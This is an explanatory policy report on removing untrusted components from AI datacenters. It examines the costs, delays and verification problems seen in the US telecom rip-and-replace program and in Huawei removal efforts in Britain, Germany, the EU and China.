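# Removing untrusted components from AI datacenters: cost, time and proof

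## What untrusted components are and how they can be removed

An untrusted component is a part that a government or operator will not rely on because of who made it, where it was made or what is inside it. In the United States, the label applies mostly to Chinese products. The US government started with phone networks, and since 2022 it has paid small carriers to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2026 it turned to the datacenters that train and run AI models. According to Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models of one datacenter part, the optical transceiver. Such a ban would not affect parts already installed in datacenters, and removing those is a much bigger job than blocking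 new imports.

### Inside a frontier AI datacenter

A frontier AI datacenter is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of accelerator chips, the processors that do the arithmetic behind the strongest AI models. Each server contains a few accelerators, an ordinary processor and memory, and sits in a rack with other servers. Most server boards also have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when its main system is off. This remote control helps staff look after many thousands of machines, but it would also be useful to an intruder.

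Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Switches and routers direct this traffic, and fiber-optic cables carry it over all but the shortest distances. Each end of a fiber link needs an optical transceiver, a small module that converts electrical signals from the chips into light and back. Some datacenters need millions of transceivers, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026).

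Heavier equipment surrounds the computers. Transformers and switchgear bring in power, batteries supply it during an outage, and inverters convert the batteries' direct current into the alternating current that the site uses. Pumps and chillers remove heat. A building management system reads sensors and adjusts valves, fans and breakers. Hardly any of this equipment handles AI data, but the computers cannot run for long without it.

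The concern is with logic-bearing components, which process instructions or data and so could carry hidden functions. They include accelerators, switches and management controllers, as well as the control boards in chillers and battery cabinets, which are easier to overlook. Steel racks and pipes are not included because, although they can be badly made, nobody can reprogram them.

### Model weights and the three harms

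The model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up an AI model, may be the most valuable thing in the datacenter. Whoever copies them has the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that stole them would skip the training run, which takes a huge number of chips, and would need far fewer to run the model. It could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and study the copy for weaknesses to exploit wherever the original is in use.

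The planned transceiver ban aims to keep Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at US datacenters, Gulf Times reported. Malware is mostly a means to theft or disruption. Theft requires moving a very large file out of the building past whoever monitors outbound traffic, while disruption requires only a short incoming signal or a timer set at the factory. The reporting on the ban describes all three as things such parts could do, but cites no case of a transceiver caught doing any of them.

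The same parts matter for compute governance, which means using control over AI chips and datacenters to monitor or limit what people do with AI. A government that wants to use a datacenter's own switches and controllers to monitor what runs there must be able to trust the data they report.

### What makes a component untrusted

Distrust of this kind is a legal and political judgment that requires no laboratory finding. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that Congress or a national security agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. Some products are listed because of who made them, as Huawei's and ZTE's have been since March 2021, and others because of where they come from, as foreign-made routers have been since March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes this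 as a shift from listing particular companies to listing whole categories of product, with rules that name no country but that most readers take to be aimed at China. Equipment can also be listed for what it contains, as equipment with built-in software from the Russian firm Kaspersky has been since 2024. CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the FCC voted in July 2026 to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed companies.

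An untrusted component may therefore be harmless. CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade group, told the FCC that the listed makers' common trait is exposure to a foreign adversary's control or influence. A clean test of one unit does not rule out that risk, because the maker can later send out different firmware.

### Three ways to be rid of them

Under a ban on new models, the regulator stops new products from entering the market and leaves installed equipment in place. The FCC does this by refusing to authorize listed equipment, since most electronic devices need its authorization before anyone may import or sell them. Models that the FCC authorized before the listing can normally stay on sale, but any new variant needs a new authorization, as Morrison Foerster explain. For example, the FCC listed foreign-made power inverters in July 2026, and an FCC explainer confirms that existing models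 may still be imported, sold and used.

Such a ban can be very mild. For transceivers, officials have considered a threshold of 3.2 terabits per second, AsiaOne reported, and Morgan Stanley does not expect makers to ramp up production of transceivers that fast until 2028. A ban at that threshold would remove nothing from running datacenters and keep very little out of those that open next year. A stricter ban would matter a great deal, because most of the building is still to come. The market tracker Cleanview counted 1,427 US datacenter buildings in operation in November 2026 and 3,207 under construction or planned (cited in 王, 2026, *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了，白宫已经被厂商“围攻”*). Keeping a part out of an unbuilt datacenter is far easier than removing it from a working one, provided another company can supply the part.

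A removal order goes further and requires operators to take out equipment already in use. It is the only one of the three methods that removes installed parts by a set date. It is also the most expensive, because operators have to buy replacements early, pay for installation and accept some downtime, even though the old equipment may have had years of service left.

The third way is to wait for the refresh cycle, the interval after which an operator routinely replaces equipment. For computing hardware the wait may be fairly short. Microsoft's capital spending reached $45.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, 王 reported, with about three-quarters going to short-lived assets such as processors. Networks can age quickly too. Some capacity that Microsoft had arranged to get from other companies arrived late that quarter because Microsoft had asked for network upgrades to run newer AI models,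 which the suppliers' existing equipment could not adequately support. Electrical transformers and chillers can stay in service for decades, so waiting is hardly a practical way to remove them. A refresh also removes an untrusted maker only if the operator buys the replacement from someone else, and without a ban on the maker's new models, the operator may buy from it again.

### The FCC decision of June 2026

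A ban can leave some untrusted equipment on sale, as the FCC's rules on Huawei and ZTE show. The FCC stopped authorizing the two companies' listed equipment in November 2022 but kept the authorizations it had already granted, so importers could still bring in new units of old models more than five years after the equipment was listed. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), issued by two of its offices on June 26, 2026, barred the import and marketing of covered equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, including models authorized before the 2022 rules. The ban took effect on July 16, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC* (2026). Some listed products, such as certain makers' surveillance cameras, are covered only for particular uses and remain on sale for others.

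Operators may keep using the equipment they already have. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that had argued for the ban, also says this, but it describes the old authorizations as revoked. The FCC said explicitly that it had limited them and had not revoked them. The difference matters because owners may use a device only while its authorization stands, so revocation would have put installed equipment in question too. Under the limits, a carrier that learned in June that its model of base station posed an unacceptable risk to the country could lawfully keep using it.

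The decision does put a little pressure on those owners. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, asked the FCC to exempt spare parts, updates and replacements for existing devices, or else to set up a way to reimburse users for replacing them. The FCC refused both, saying that letting in replacements would defeat the purpose of the ban. An owner whose banned unit fails therefore cannot import another like it, so the ban speeds up the refresh cycle without setting a deadline or paying anyone. The FCC also rejected trade groups' request for a phased start, reasoning that advance warning would encourage importers to flood the market. A removal order could hardly begin so abruptly, because operators need time to find and install replacements.

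### The telecom comparison

The largest US attempt at removal is the telecom replacement program, often called "rip and replace". Congress provided for it in a March 2020 law, and the FCC runs it. The program reimburses carriers, nearly all with two million customers or fewer, for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025). A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation must repay the money, so for carriers that join, the program works much like a removal order with reimbursement. By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of 126 small-carrier projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

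This program is useful to anyone planning the same job in a datacenter because it has produced a long public record of what goes wrong when companies have to replace distrusted equipment in networks that people are using. Carriers must file a status update every 90 days and a spending report twice a year, and the FCC reports to Congress every 180 days. Carriers told the FCC about shortages of money and labor, late supplies and bad weather.

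Much of that trouble comes from working in rural areas, though. *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) describes four typical carriers, Bristol Bay, Eltopia, Mark Twain and Rise Internet, which are all rural and needed more time after a deadline in May 2026. Country Wireless had equipment in northern Wisconsin on structures whose owner allows only crews it has certified, and few such crews serve the area. According to an FCC order, the crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew, and its replacement could not start before September 2026. A datacenter operator has no towers to climb, and its equipment is concentrated indoors at a few sites with technicians on hand all year.

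The two cases differ even more in financial resources. The program's first funding covered only 39.5% of small carriers' approved costs, and the shortfall delayed most of the projects that needed extensions. Microsoft's capital spending for one quarter is about nine times the entire program's approved cost.

In other respects, datacenters are harder to clear of untrusted parts. The carriers had to find the products of two companies, usually labeled with the maker's name. A datacenter operator may have to look for far more parts, which are small and sit inside other firms' machines. Replacements are also harder to get. CTIA told the FCC that carriers have alternatives to the listed telecom equipment, but AsiaOne reported that Chinese firms hold two-thirds of the world market for optical transceivers and that their US competitors lack the scale to replace them. Idle AI chips also cost more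 than idle telecom equipment. The telecom record therefore probably overstates the labor and funding problems a datacenter would face and understates the supply problems. It is probably most reliable as a guide to the order of the work.

### The order of the job

Removal has six steps, and a delay in one can undermine another. For example, carriers based their first cost estimates on 2021 prices, then waited years for full funding while prices rose.

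1. Scope. The government or the operator decides which makers, countries and kinds of part count as untrusted, and whether the rule stops at whole products or reaches the chips inside them.
2. Inventory. The operator finds every such part on its sites, including those inside equipment that carries another company's name.
3. Cost. It estimates the price of new parts, labor and lost computing time, and settles with the government who will pay.
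4. Supply. It orders replacements from makers it does trust. If those makers cannot produce enough, their output sets the pace for everything that follows.
5. Replacement. Technicians swap the parts in stages, test the new ones and keep the rest of the site running.
6. Proof. The operator shows an outsider that the untrusted parts are gone. The telecom program splits this in two. A carrier first files a final certification, its signed statement that it has removed, replaced and disposed of all covered equipment. Closeout comes later, when the program's administrator checks payments and compliance and ends the carrier's participation.

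## What the US telecom replacement program cost and how long it took

Congress created the telecom replacement program in March 2020 and gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish. More than six years later, carriers had certified fewer than half their projects as complete. For almost three years the program had well under half the money it needed, which caused much of the delay. But over half the projects needed extra time after a deadline that fell a full year after the money arrived.

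### From $1.8 billion to $5 billion

In a survey that the FCC published in September 2020, carriers estimated that replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion, which was much too low. That December, Congress provided $1.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The survey had covered only carriers that qualified for federal telecom subsidies, but Congress also opened the program to others. Participants now include a Texas school district and Gogo, which supplies wireless service to aircraft.

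Carriers in the survey also had no official prices to work from. In August 2021 the FCC issued a catalog of price ranges for the usual expenses of replacing a network. Applicants could use the catalog's figures or submit their own estimates with supporting documents and a certification of good faith. When applications closed in January 2022, carriers had asked for about $5.6 billion, three times the survey's total.

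Many of the applications were deficient, often because the carrier had not backed up its cost estimates. The law gave carriers 15 days to correct deficiencies. By the end of the review in July 2022, demand had fallen to about $5.26 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Second Report* (2023). The FCC counts $4.98 billion of estimates as approved and reasonable, including about $4.64 billion from carriers with two million customers or fewer. These figures are all estimates from before most of the work had begun.

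### Two-fifths of the money

The law required the FCC to fund small carriers first. Their cost estimates came to more than twice the appropriation, so in July 2022 the FCC allocated each small carrier about 39.5% of its approved estimate. Participating carriers still had to remove all of their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC denied all 45 applications from the only large applicant, the network operator Level 3, for lack of money.

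The deadline rule gave carriers a reason to wait. A carrier had a year after approval to file its first claim, and the first payment started a one-year clock for finishing the entire job. Many carriers filed on or near the last permitted day, July 17, 2023, because they knew that payment would start the clock, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Third Report* (2024). Waiting was sensible for a carrier that had only two-fifths of its money. Four carriers missed the filing deadline, which under the rules forfeits the allocation.

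The late rush produced a backlog. Claims received rose from 5,531 at the end of June 2023 to 12,983 at the end of December, and about 26% of carriers complained that slow reviews were holding them up. Every claim has to match an invoice to a line in the carrier's cost estimate. Reviewers at Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that administers the fund, and at the FCC then compare the price with the cost catalog. They ask whether the expense is typical of such a replacement, what the alternatives would have cost and whether the new equipment does more than the old. The FCC blamed the slow reviews mainly on the number of claims and missing information in them. Reviews have since become faster, averaging about 14 days in early 2026.

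By October 2023, 47% of carriers named lack of money as an obstacle, and 19% said they could not finish without more. By early January 2024, the FCC had extended deadlines for eleven carriers. It accepted lack of money as a reason for seven and supply problems for eight. For four carriers, supply problems were the only reason, so a lack of parts was already delaying some projects while the program was short of money.

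### The loan and the new deadline

In December 2024, Congress allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, the difference between the appropriation and the approved estimates. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025. On April 15 it raised the allocation of every small carrier still at work to 100% of its original approved estimate, and on May 8 it made the first payments from the new money. Those payments restarted the one-year period, so the deadline for nearly everyone became May 8, 2026.

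The FCC will repay the loan by auctioning AWS-3 licenses, rights to use certain mobile frequencies. It released its list of approved bidders on May 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Congress found the money without a second appropriation, but the loan came almost three years after the FCC had cut carriers' allocations, and the auction comes four years after carriers told the FCC how much they needed.

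Level 3 received what was left of the loan, which covered 29.79% of its estimated costs. Its first payment came on May 27, 2026, so it has until May 27, 2027 to finish the work. The small carriers faced a similar shortfall and deadline in 2022.

The new money also temporarily lowered the official count of finished projects. Carriers that had certified completion under the old allocations could use the new funds for further work, and then had to certify again. The FCC therefore stopped counting most of the earlier certifications, and its total fell to 13, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025). The table gives the totals from four of the FCC's reports to Congress.

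| Date | Claims received | Claims approved | Final certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | 5,531 | $190 million | 1 |
| December 2023–January 2024 | 12,983 | $397 million | 5 |
| November–December 2025 | 50,371 | $1,335 million | 13 |
| May–June 2026 | 57,743 | $1,493 million | 53 |

Certifications quadrupled in the six months around the deadline. Some of that increase came from carriers certifying work they had already finished, since in December 2025 another 23 carriers had reported finishing but had not yet certified it. The deadline still seems to have had an effect, even if it only made carriers file sooner.

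### The position since June 2026

The FCC reported that, besides the 53 certified projects out of 126, carriers had begun closeout for 22 by mid-June 2026 and completed it for 12. Closeout comes well after the work because a carrier has 120 days from its deadline to submit its last invoices and can extend that by another 120 days. The FCC's next full count is due around December 12, 2026.

The 126 projects are applications, and one carrier can have many of them. Viaero Wireless of Colorado has 22. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order of May 1, gave more time to 27 carriers, which together had 65 applications, just over half of the program. Most of them received the maximum of six months, to November 8, 2026. Four more carriers, with five applications, received extensions in June. Five of the eleven carriers whose deadlines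 the FCC had extended in 2023 received another extension in May 2026.

The FCC wrote in May that it expected everyone to finish without further extensions, but in September it granted second extensions to four carriers (FCC, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests*, 2026). One of them, NfinityLink, now has until March 8, 2027. The FCC also turned down two requests in March 2026 for lack of detail. One was from WorldCell, which applied again with more evidence and received its extension in May.

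Some unfinished projects no longer have any Huawei equipment in them. Advantage Cellular had removed all of its covered equipment by May 2026 and was waiting for the last three pieces of new equipment. Nemont, Velocity and Flat Wireless had also removed everything but had not finished the replacements. Southern Ohio Communication Services had installed all of its new equipment too, and needed more time only because its disposal contractor was slow. In terms of security, these carriers had done most of what Congress wanted. Viaero, by contrast, still had Huawei equipment on its towers and promised to remove it by the end of 2026.

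The official completion rate therefore understates how much equipment has been removed, though the FCC publishes no total for removal alone. A government that ordered removal from datacenters would know more about the remaining risk if it tracked removal separately from replacement.

### Delay from missing money and delay from other causes

The table shows the share of carriers that named each obstacle in their status updates, according to the FCC's summary for Congress.

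| Obstacle | April 2023 | October 2023 | Mid-2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | 39% | 47% | no figure | no longer cited | not listed |
| Supply of equipment | 48% | 41% | 39% | 17% | 35% |
| Labor | 14% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 8% | 10% | 17% | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and site access | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | 11% |

Carriers stopped listing lack of money as a problem within months of full funding. Supply problems became less common at first, but by March 2026 they were nearly as common as before the loan. The share of carriers with supply problems doubled between the December 2025 report to Congress, which used September figures, and the next report. Complaints about labor rose by two-thirds, and complaints about weather almost quadrupled.

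These increases probably overstate how much conditions worsened. The March figures come from 80 updates and cover only carriers still at work, because carriers stop filing updates once they certify completion. Those with easier projects are more likely to have finished already. Carriers also had more reason to mention obstacles as the deadline approached, because the FCC grants extensions only for delays beyond a carrier's control. But the petitions for more time include vendors' emails and delivery dates, and many of the shortages they describe were new in 2026.

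It is hard to say how much of the delay the funding gap caused. Small carriers waited 33 months, from July 2022 to April 2025, for their full allocations, but the program did not spend all of its first appropriation, $1.9 billion, in that time. Even at the end of November 2025, seven months after full funding, the FCC had approved only $1.34 billion in claims. The money was divided among carriers in advance, so some must have used up their shares. Many others probably held back because a carrier with 40% of the cost in hand takes a serious risk if it signs contracts for the whole job.

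The period after May 2025 is a better guide to how long the work takes when money is available. Carriers finished 42% of the projects in about 13 months. The FCC gave most of the others 18 months in total, and one has 22 months. These figures somewhat understate the time needed, because the carriers had been planning since 2022 and many had already done a good part of the work. A datacenter operator that funds its own replacement could avoid the wait for Congress, but it would not have that head start.

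### What held up carriers that had the money

In its May 2026 order, the FCC relied mainly on problems with the supply of parts for 13 of the 27 carriers, more than for any other cause. It relied mainly on permits, leases and similar approvals for seven, weather for three, access to customers' premises for two and holds on payment for two. Nearly every carrier gave other reasons too, and the FCC discussed only the strongest, so each count is a minimum.

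Datacenter construction caused some of the shortages. Viaero was waiting for power distribution units, which datacenter builders also wanted. NfinityLink had to find a new vendor for its core network equipment after the first missed its delivery date, and the new one needed up to 12 months because datacenter construction had limited the supply. WorldCell could not get servers and switches with current memory chips, which were scarce worldwide. A datacenter operator that had to replace parts would compete for some of the same products, although it would be a far more important customer than a rural phone company.

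A few missing items could delay an entire project. Advantage Cellular ordered its last three pieces of equipment in November 2025 for delivery in February. The vendor postponed delivery repeatedly, finally to May 18, ten days after the deadline. Installing the equipment would take only a few days. Viaero told the FCC that a crew cannot start at a site until every piece of equipment has arrived, so a late part can disrupt the schedule at several sites.

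Other carriers received wrong or damaged equipment, or their supplier stopped making what they needed. Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026 and found that the model its vendor had chosen did not work with its network. The right one was not due until the end of May, and Pine then needed ten weeks to tune the network. Plateau's supplier stopped making the devices Plateau installs at customers' premises. Plateau needed 3,000 and had so far ordered 800 from another company. Nemont sent back a truckload of equipment that had been damaged on the way.

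Gogo's difficulty may be the most relevant to a datacenter. It could not run its old and new networks at the same time, so it had to test the new one fully, including in flight, before switching over the whole country at once. Testing could not begin until its vendor delivered the final software, which was many months late. A datacenter operator that can replace equipment one section at a time is in a better position, but one whose new switches cannot work alongside the old ones might also have to switch everything at once.

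Carriers sometimes waited a long time for permits and good weather, but a datacenter operator would mostly avoid these delays. Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land, where a permit typically took 15 months, and in some places 30 or even 51. TelAlaska could move its equipment only by barge, generally between May and September. At one of Pine Belt's towers, a migratory bird's nest stopped work until the autumn.

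Access to other people's property could matter more, at least in datacenters that rent space to customers. Point Broadband had to replace equipment at 1,500 customers' premises before it could remove the Huawei routers at its own sites, and it needed those customers to let its technicians in. A datacenter landlord might likewise have to wait for its tenants to agree to downtime.

Even with full funding, some companies still had payment problems, and a small company could struggle if its suppliers wanted to be paid before its reimbursements arrived. The FCC had put payments to Flat Wireless and SI Wireless on hold, which both said prevented them from finishing. Eltopia's equipment vendor refused to ship until it received a deposit, which Eltopia said it could not pay because its reimbursements were late, according to the FCC's earlier notice of June 10, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests*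 (2026).

### Why the final cost is still unknown

By late May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the $4.98 billion in approved estimates, and carriers had completed 42% of the projects. The work may turn out to cost less than expected, but comparing these percentages does not establish that.

Dividing $1.49 billion by 42%, which gives about $3.6 billion, is not a sound way to predict the total cost. The percentage of projects completed counts every application equally, whatever its size, so it will run ahead of the percentage of money spent if small projects finish first. Some of the $1.49 billion also went to unfinished projects, because carriers can claim for equipment and labor long before they are done.

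Payments also lag behind the work. A carrier that finished in May 2026 could send in invoices until September, or until early 2027 with an extension, and reviewers would then need time to check them. According to the FCC, carriers reported having spent $1.4 billion by the end of June 2025, more than the FCC had approved by the end of that November.

Some carriers seem to have made real savings. When the FCC distributed the loan money in April 2025, it gave none to carriers that had already completed closeout without using all of their first allocation. That allocation was 39.5% of the approved estimate, so any carrier in this group finished for less than two-fifths of what it had expected to claim. The FCC does not say how many there were, and they may have had unusually simple projects, but an estimate can evidently be that far off even after a federal review.

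Payments have also been slower than one would expect if the estimates were right. Between December 2023 and November 2025, the FCC approved about $41 million in claims a month. Over the next six months, with full funding in place and the deadline approaching, it approved about $26 million a month. At that rate, small carriers would need another ten years to claim the rest of their $4.64 billion. Either they still have large invoices to send, which is plausible given how much equipment arrived late, or the program will cost much less than estimated.

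The $1.49 billion is a minimum for now. The program's total cannot go much above $4.7 billion unless the FCC raises the allocations, because small carriers can claim up to $4.64 billion and Level 3 can claim only a fraction of its estimates. Carriers could spend more than their allocations, and they must cover the difference themselves. The FCC set the allocations at 100% of the original estimates, and carriers have complained throughout that prices rose after they filed those estimates.

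## How Britain, the European Union and China have removed distrusted equipment

The small carriers in the US program could do little until they received public money. In Britain and Germany, national phone companies with millions of customers have been removing Huawei equipment at their own expense. The European Union (EU) may soon require the same across its 27 member countries. China has spent years replacing American technology in its government offices, and in 2025 it reportedly told some AI datacenters to remove foreign chips.

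The European rules treat the core of a phone network differently from the access network. The core consists of the central systems that identify customers and direct their calls and data. The access network connects customers to the core, and in a mobile network it is mostly radio equipment at thousands of sites. Governments usually want distrusted equipment removed from the core first because the core is more sensitive, and it also has far fewer machines.

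### Britain

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the network core and limit it to 35% of the access network. In July, after US sanctions had cut Huawei off from American semiconductor technology, the government announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. BT and Vodafone had warned that removal would take at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. The deadline gave them about two and a half years more than that.

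Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge, told Parliament that all this would cost up to £2 billion and delay Britain's 5G network by two to three years. Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* gives his breakdown. The January restrictions accounted for up to £1 billion and a year's delay, and the ban on new purchases for up to £500 million and another year. Removing the remaining equipment by 2027 would add only "hundreds of millions". By these estimates, banning new purchases cost about as much as removing the old equipment, or more. This is probably because the long deadline meant operators could do much of the removal while upgrading their radio equipment, which they do anyway.

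The government left the operators to pay. BT told investors in January 2020 that the first restrictions would cost it about £500 million over five years, and in July it said it could meet the stricter order within that amount.

The policy became legally binding only in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*, the directions immediately banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and required operators to remove Huawei equipment from the core by December 31, 2023 and from all of 5G by the end of 2027. The core deadline was originally January 2023. The government moved it after the industry objected that the timetable was unrealistic, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*.

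BT missed the later date too. It said that over 99% of its core traffic, including all 4G and 5G data and voice calls, ran on other companies' equipment, according to *BT reportedly missed deadline to rip out Huawei kit* (2024). The rest came from its old 2G and 3G services. Share of traffic can overstate how much equipment has been removed, because a system that carries less than 1% of traffic can still be a complete Huawei system inside the core.

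Earlier in 2023, BT had met a deadline to reduce Huawei's share of its radio network, according to Comms Business' *BT misses deadline for Huawei removal*. So a rich company with almost four years' notice reduced Huawei's share across thousands of radio sites on time but missed the deadline for its core network. An operator can clear radio sites one at a time, but it cannot switch off a core system until every service that depends on it has moved or closed. The law allowed fines of up to 10% of revenue or £100,000 a day.

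Little is publicly known about progress towards the 2027 deadline, now about a year away. The telecom regulator, Ofcom, collects information from the operators and reports to the responsible minister, who decides whether they have complied. When someone asked in March 2026 whether the four biggest mobile operators had met each stage of the order, Ofcom replied that it did not hold that information, suggested asking the ministry, and added that exceptions for national security might apply to future requests (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Outsiders in Britain mostly have to rely on what the operators choose to disclose, whereas the FCC's reports to Congress let anyone follow the progress of the much smaller US carriers.

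### Germany

Germany negotiated a slower and narrower removal. In July 2024 the three established mobile operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the critical functions of Huawei's and ZTE's management systems, the software that configures and controls the equipment, in their access networks and in the transport networks that carry traffic between sites. They can keep the Huawei radio equipment itself.

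About 58% of Germany's mobile sites, or 46,000, still use Huawei's 5G radio equipment, according to *Fact-Check*, a note by Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has campaigned against Chinese suppliers for years. Much less Chinese equipment seems to remain in the core. Strand Consult says that even the European operators with the most Chinese radio equipment have already built their 5G cores with other suppliers. If that is true of all three German operators, they should meet this month's deadline, but Strand Consult gives no separate count for Germany.

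Strand Consult estimates that replacing the remaining radio equipment would cost about €50,000 a site and €2.5 billion in all, including €1.1 billion for Deutsche Telekom. It considers this affordable, at about €29 per German. But Deutsche Telekom's share is almost four times the roughly €300 million that Strand Consult estimates the company invests in its German radio network each year. Unless the company waited until the old equipment was due for an upgrade, it would spend this money on equipment that mostly does the same job as before.

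The German agreement lowers one risk at a modest price. Whoever controls the management system can reconfigure or shut down thousands of base stations at once, so replacing it removes an obvious route for sabotage. But the base stations still run Huawei's firmware and depend on Huawei for updates. A datacenter operator that moved its management software to a trusted supplier but kept its existing switches would be left with a similar risk.

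### The European Union

The EU's common policy on risky 5G suppliers, the 5G Toolbox, has been in place since January 2020 but only recommends restrictions. Strand Consult estimates that, of about 100 5G networks in the EU, about 60 had no radio equipment from Chinese suppliers at the start of 2026 and about ten more were moving towards having none. The other 30 or so still got between 35% and 100% of their radio equipment from Chinese suppliers.

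On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a binding revision of the Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2. The Commission would publish a list of high-risk suppliers, and mobile operators would then have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from the most important parts of their networks. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the draft counts this period from the list's publication. Industry analysts have sometimes counted it from the law's passage instead. Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028, which would put the removal deadline in about 2031.

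The proposal could also cover AI datacenters. It would let the Commission restrict risky suppliers' components in many other sectors, including cloud computing, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). The 36-month limit applies only to mobile networks, so a cloud operator cannot yet tell how long it would have to remove restricted components.

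The Commission expects mobile operators to pay €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10 billion to €13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, estimates about three times as much, €30 billion to €40 billion, in *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), as reported in Huang (2026), *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*.

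Most of the gap arises because the industry figure includes €9 billion to €12 billion for transport networks and about €5 billion for fixed broadband, which the Commission left out. For mobile networks alone, the industry estimate is €16 billion to €22 billion, about 1.6 to 1.7 times the Commission's.

Both mobile estimates have weaknesses. GSMA Intelligence criticizes the Commission for not using operators' data, and researchers at the European Parliament also found gaps in the Commission's analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. The industry study uses data from seven operator groups that serve almost half of the EU's mobile connections, but these groups commissioned the study and would have to pay for the removal. For its upper figure, GSMA Intelligence assumed that all other operators would pay the same average cost per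 connection. That is probably too high, because 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with high-risk suppliers' equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the others. On the other hand, the study leaves out the remaining value of the discarded equipment and the cost of disrupted service.

Groups with ties to China have produced higher figures for the wider economy. KPMG, working with the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, estimated losses of about €368 billion over five years across many industries, including about €57 billion in telecoms. A study for the Netherlands China Business Council estimated that Dutch businesses would lose between €290 million and €2.2 billion in the first year, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). The top of that range is more than seven times the bottom, which suggests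 that costs outside telecoms are highly uncertain.

Operators might also pay more for equipment they would have bought anyway. GSMA Intelligence predict that without the Chinese suppliers, prices would rise by 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport. That would add about €8.5 billion to operators' planned investment of almost €42 billion between 2027 and 2030. These percentages come from a formula that competition authorities use to screen mergers. Strand Consult object that suppliers set prices in a world market, where Europe accounts for only about 12% of demand for radio equipment. They also say that countries that have already excluded Huawei have seen no such increases.

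In June 2026, BEREC, the joint body of the EU's telecom regulators, reported no significant economic impact in the member countries that already restrict risky suppliers (BEREC, 2026). But it warned that prices could rise and that the remaining suppliers might lack the factories and skilled staff to serve everyone at once. Countries that acted early did not have to compete with the whole EU for equipment, so their experience may be a poor guide to the effects of a common deadline.

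The 36-month deadline is in dispute. A senior Commission official defended it in March by pointing out that several EU countries had completed similar removals in less time (Tar and Swift, 2026, *EU 5G vendor phaseout timeline factors in member states' experience, official says*). BEREC would rather let operators replace equipment when it is due for renewal, unless there is evidence of an immediate security risk. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned of disrupted service and less money for new networks, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

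National governments have been softening the CSA2 proposal. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, they want a more flexible deadline that takes account of the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. In late November 2026 they also reportedly dropped the Commission's plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, because they feared economic retaliation from China. The EU could still ban or remove individual companies' equipment, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). CSA2 is not yet law, so it has not required any operator to remove equipment.

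### China

China started with office computers. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that the Communist Party had ordered government offices and public institutions to replace foreign hardware and software within three years. They were to replace 30% in 2020, 50% in 2021 and the last 20% in 2022. Analysts at the brokerage China Securities estimated that 20 million to 30 million pieces of hardware would need replacing. Software looked harder to replace, because most developers wrote for American operating systems.

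China evidently did not complete its first drive and has needed repeated deadlines, even though the state owns the buyers and can give them secret orders. In May 2022, Bloomberg reported a new order that gave central government agencies and state-backed companies two years to replace foreign-branded personal computers, at least 50 million of them in the central government alone. According to The Wall Street Journal, another order that September, called Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. The government has not published an overall cost or completion rate for these drives.

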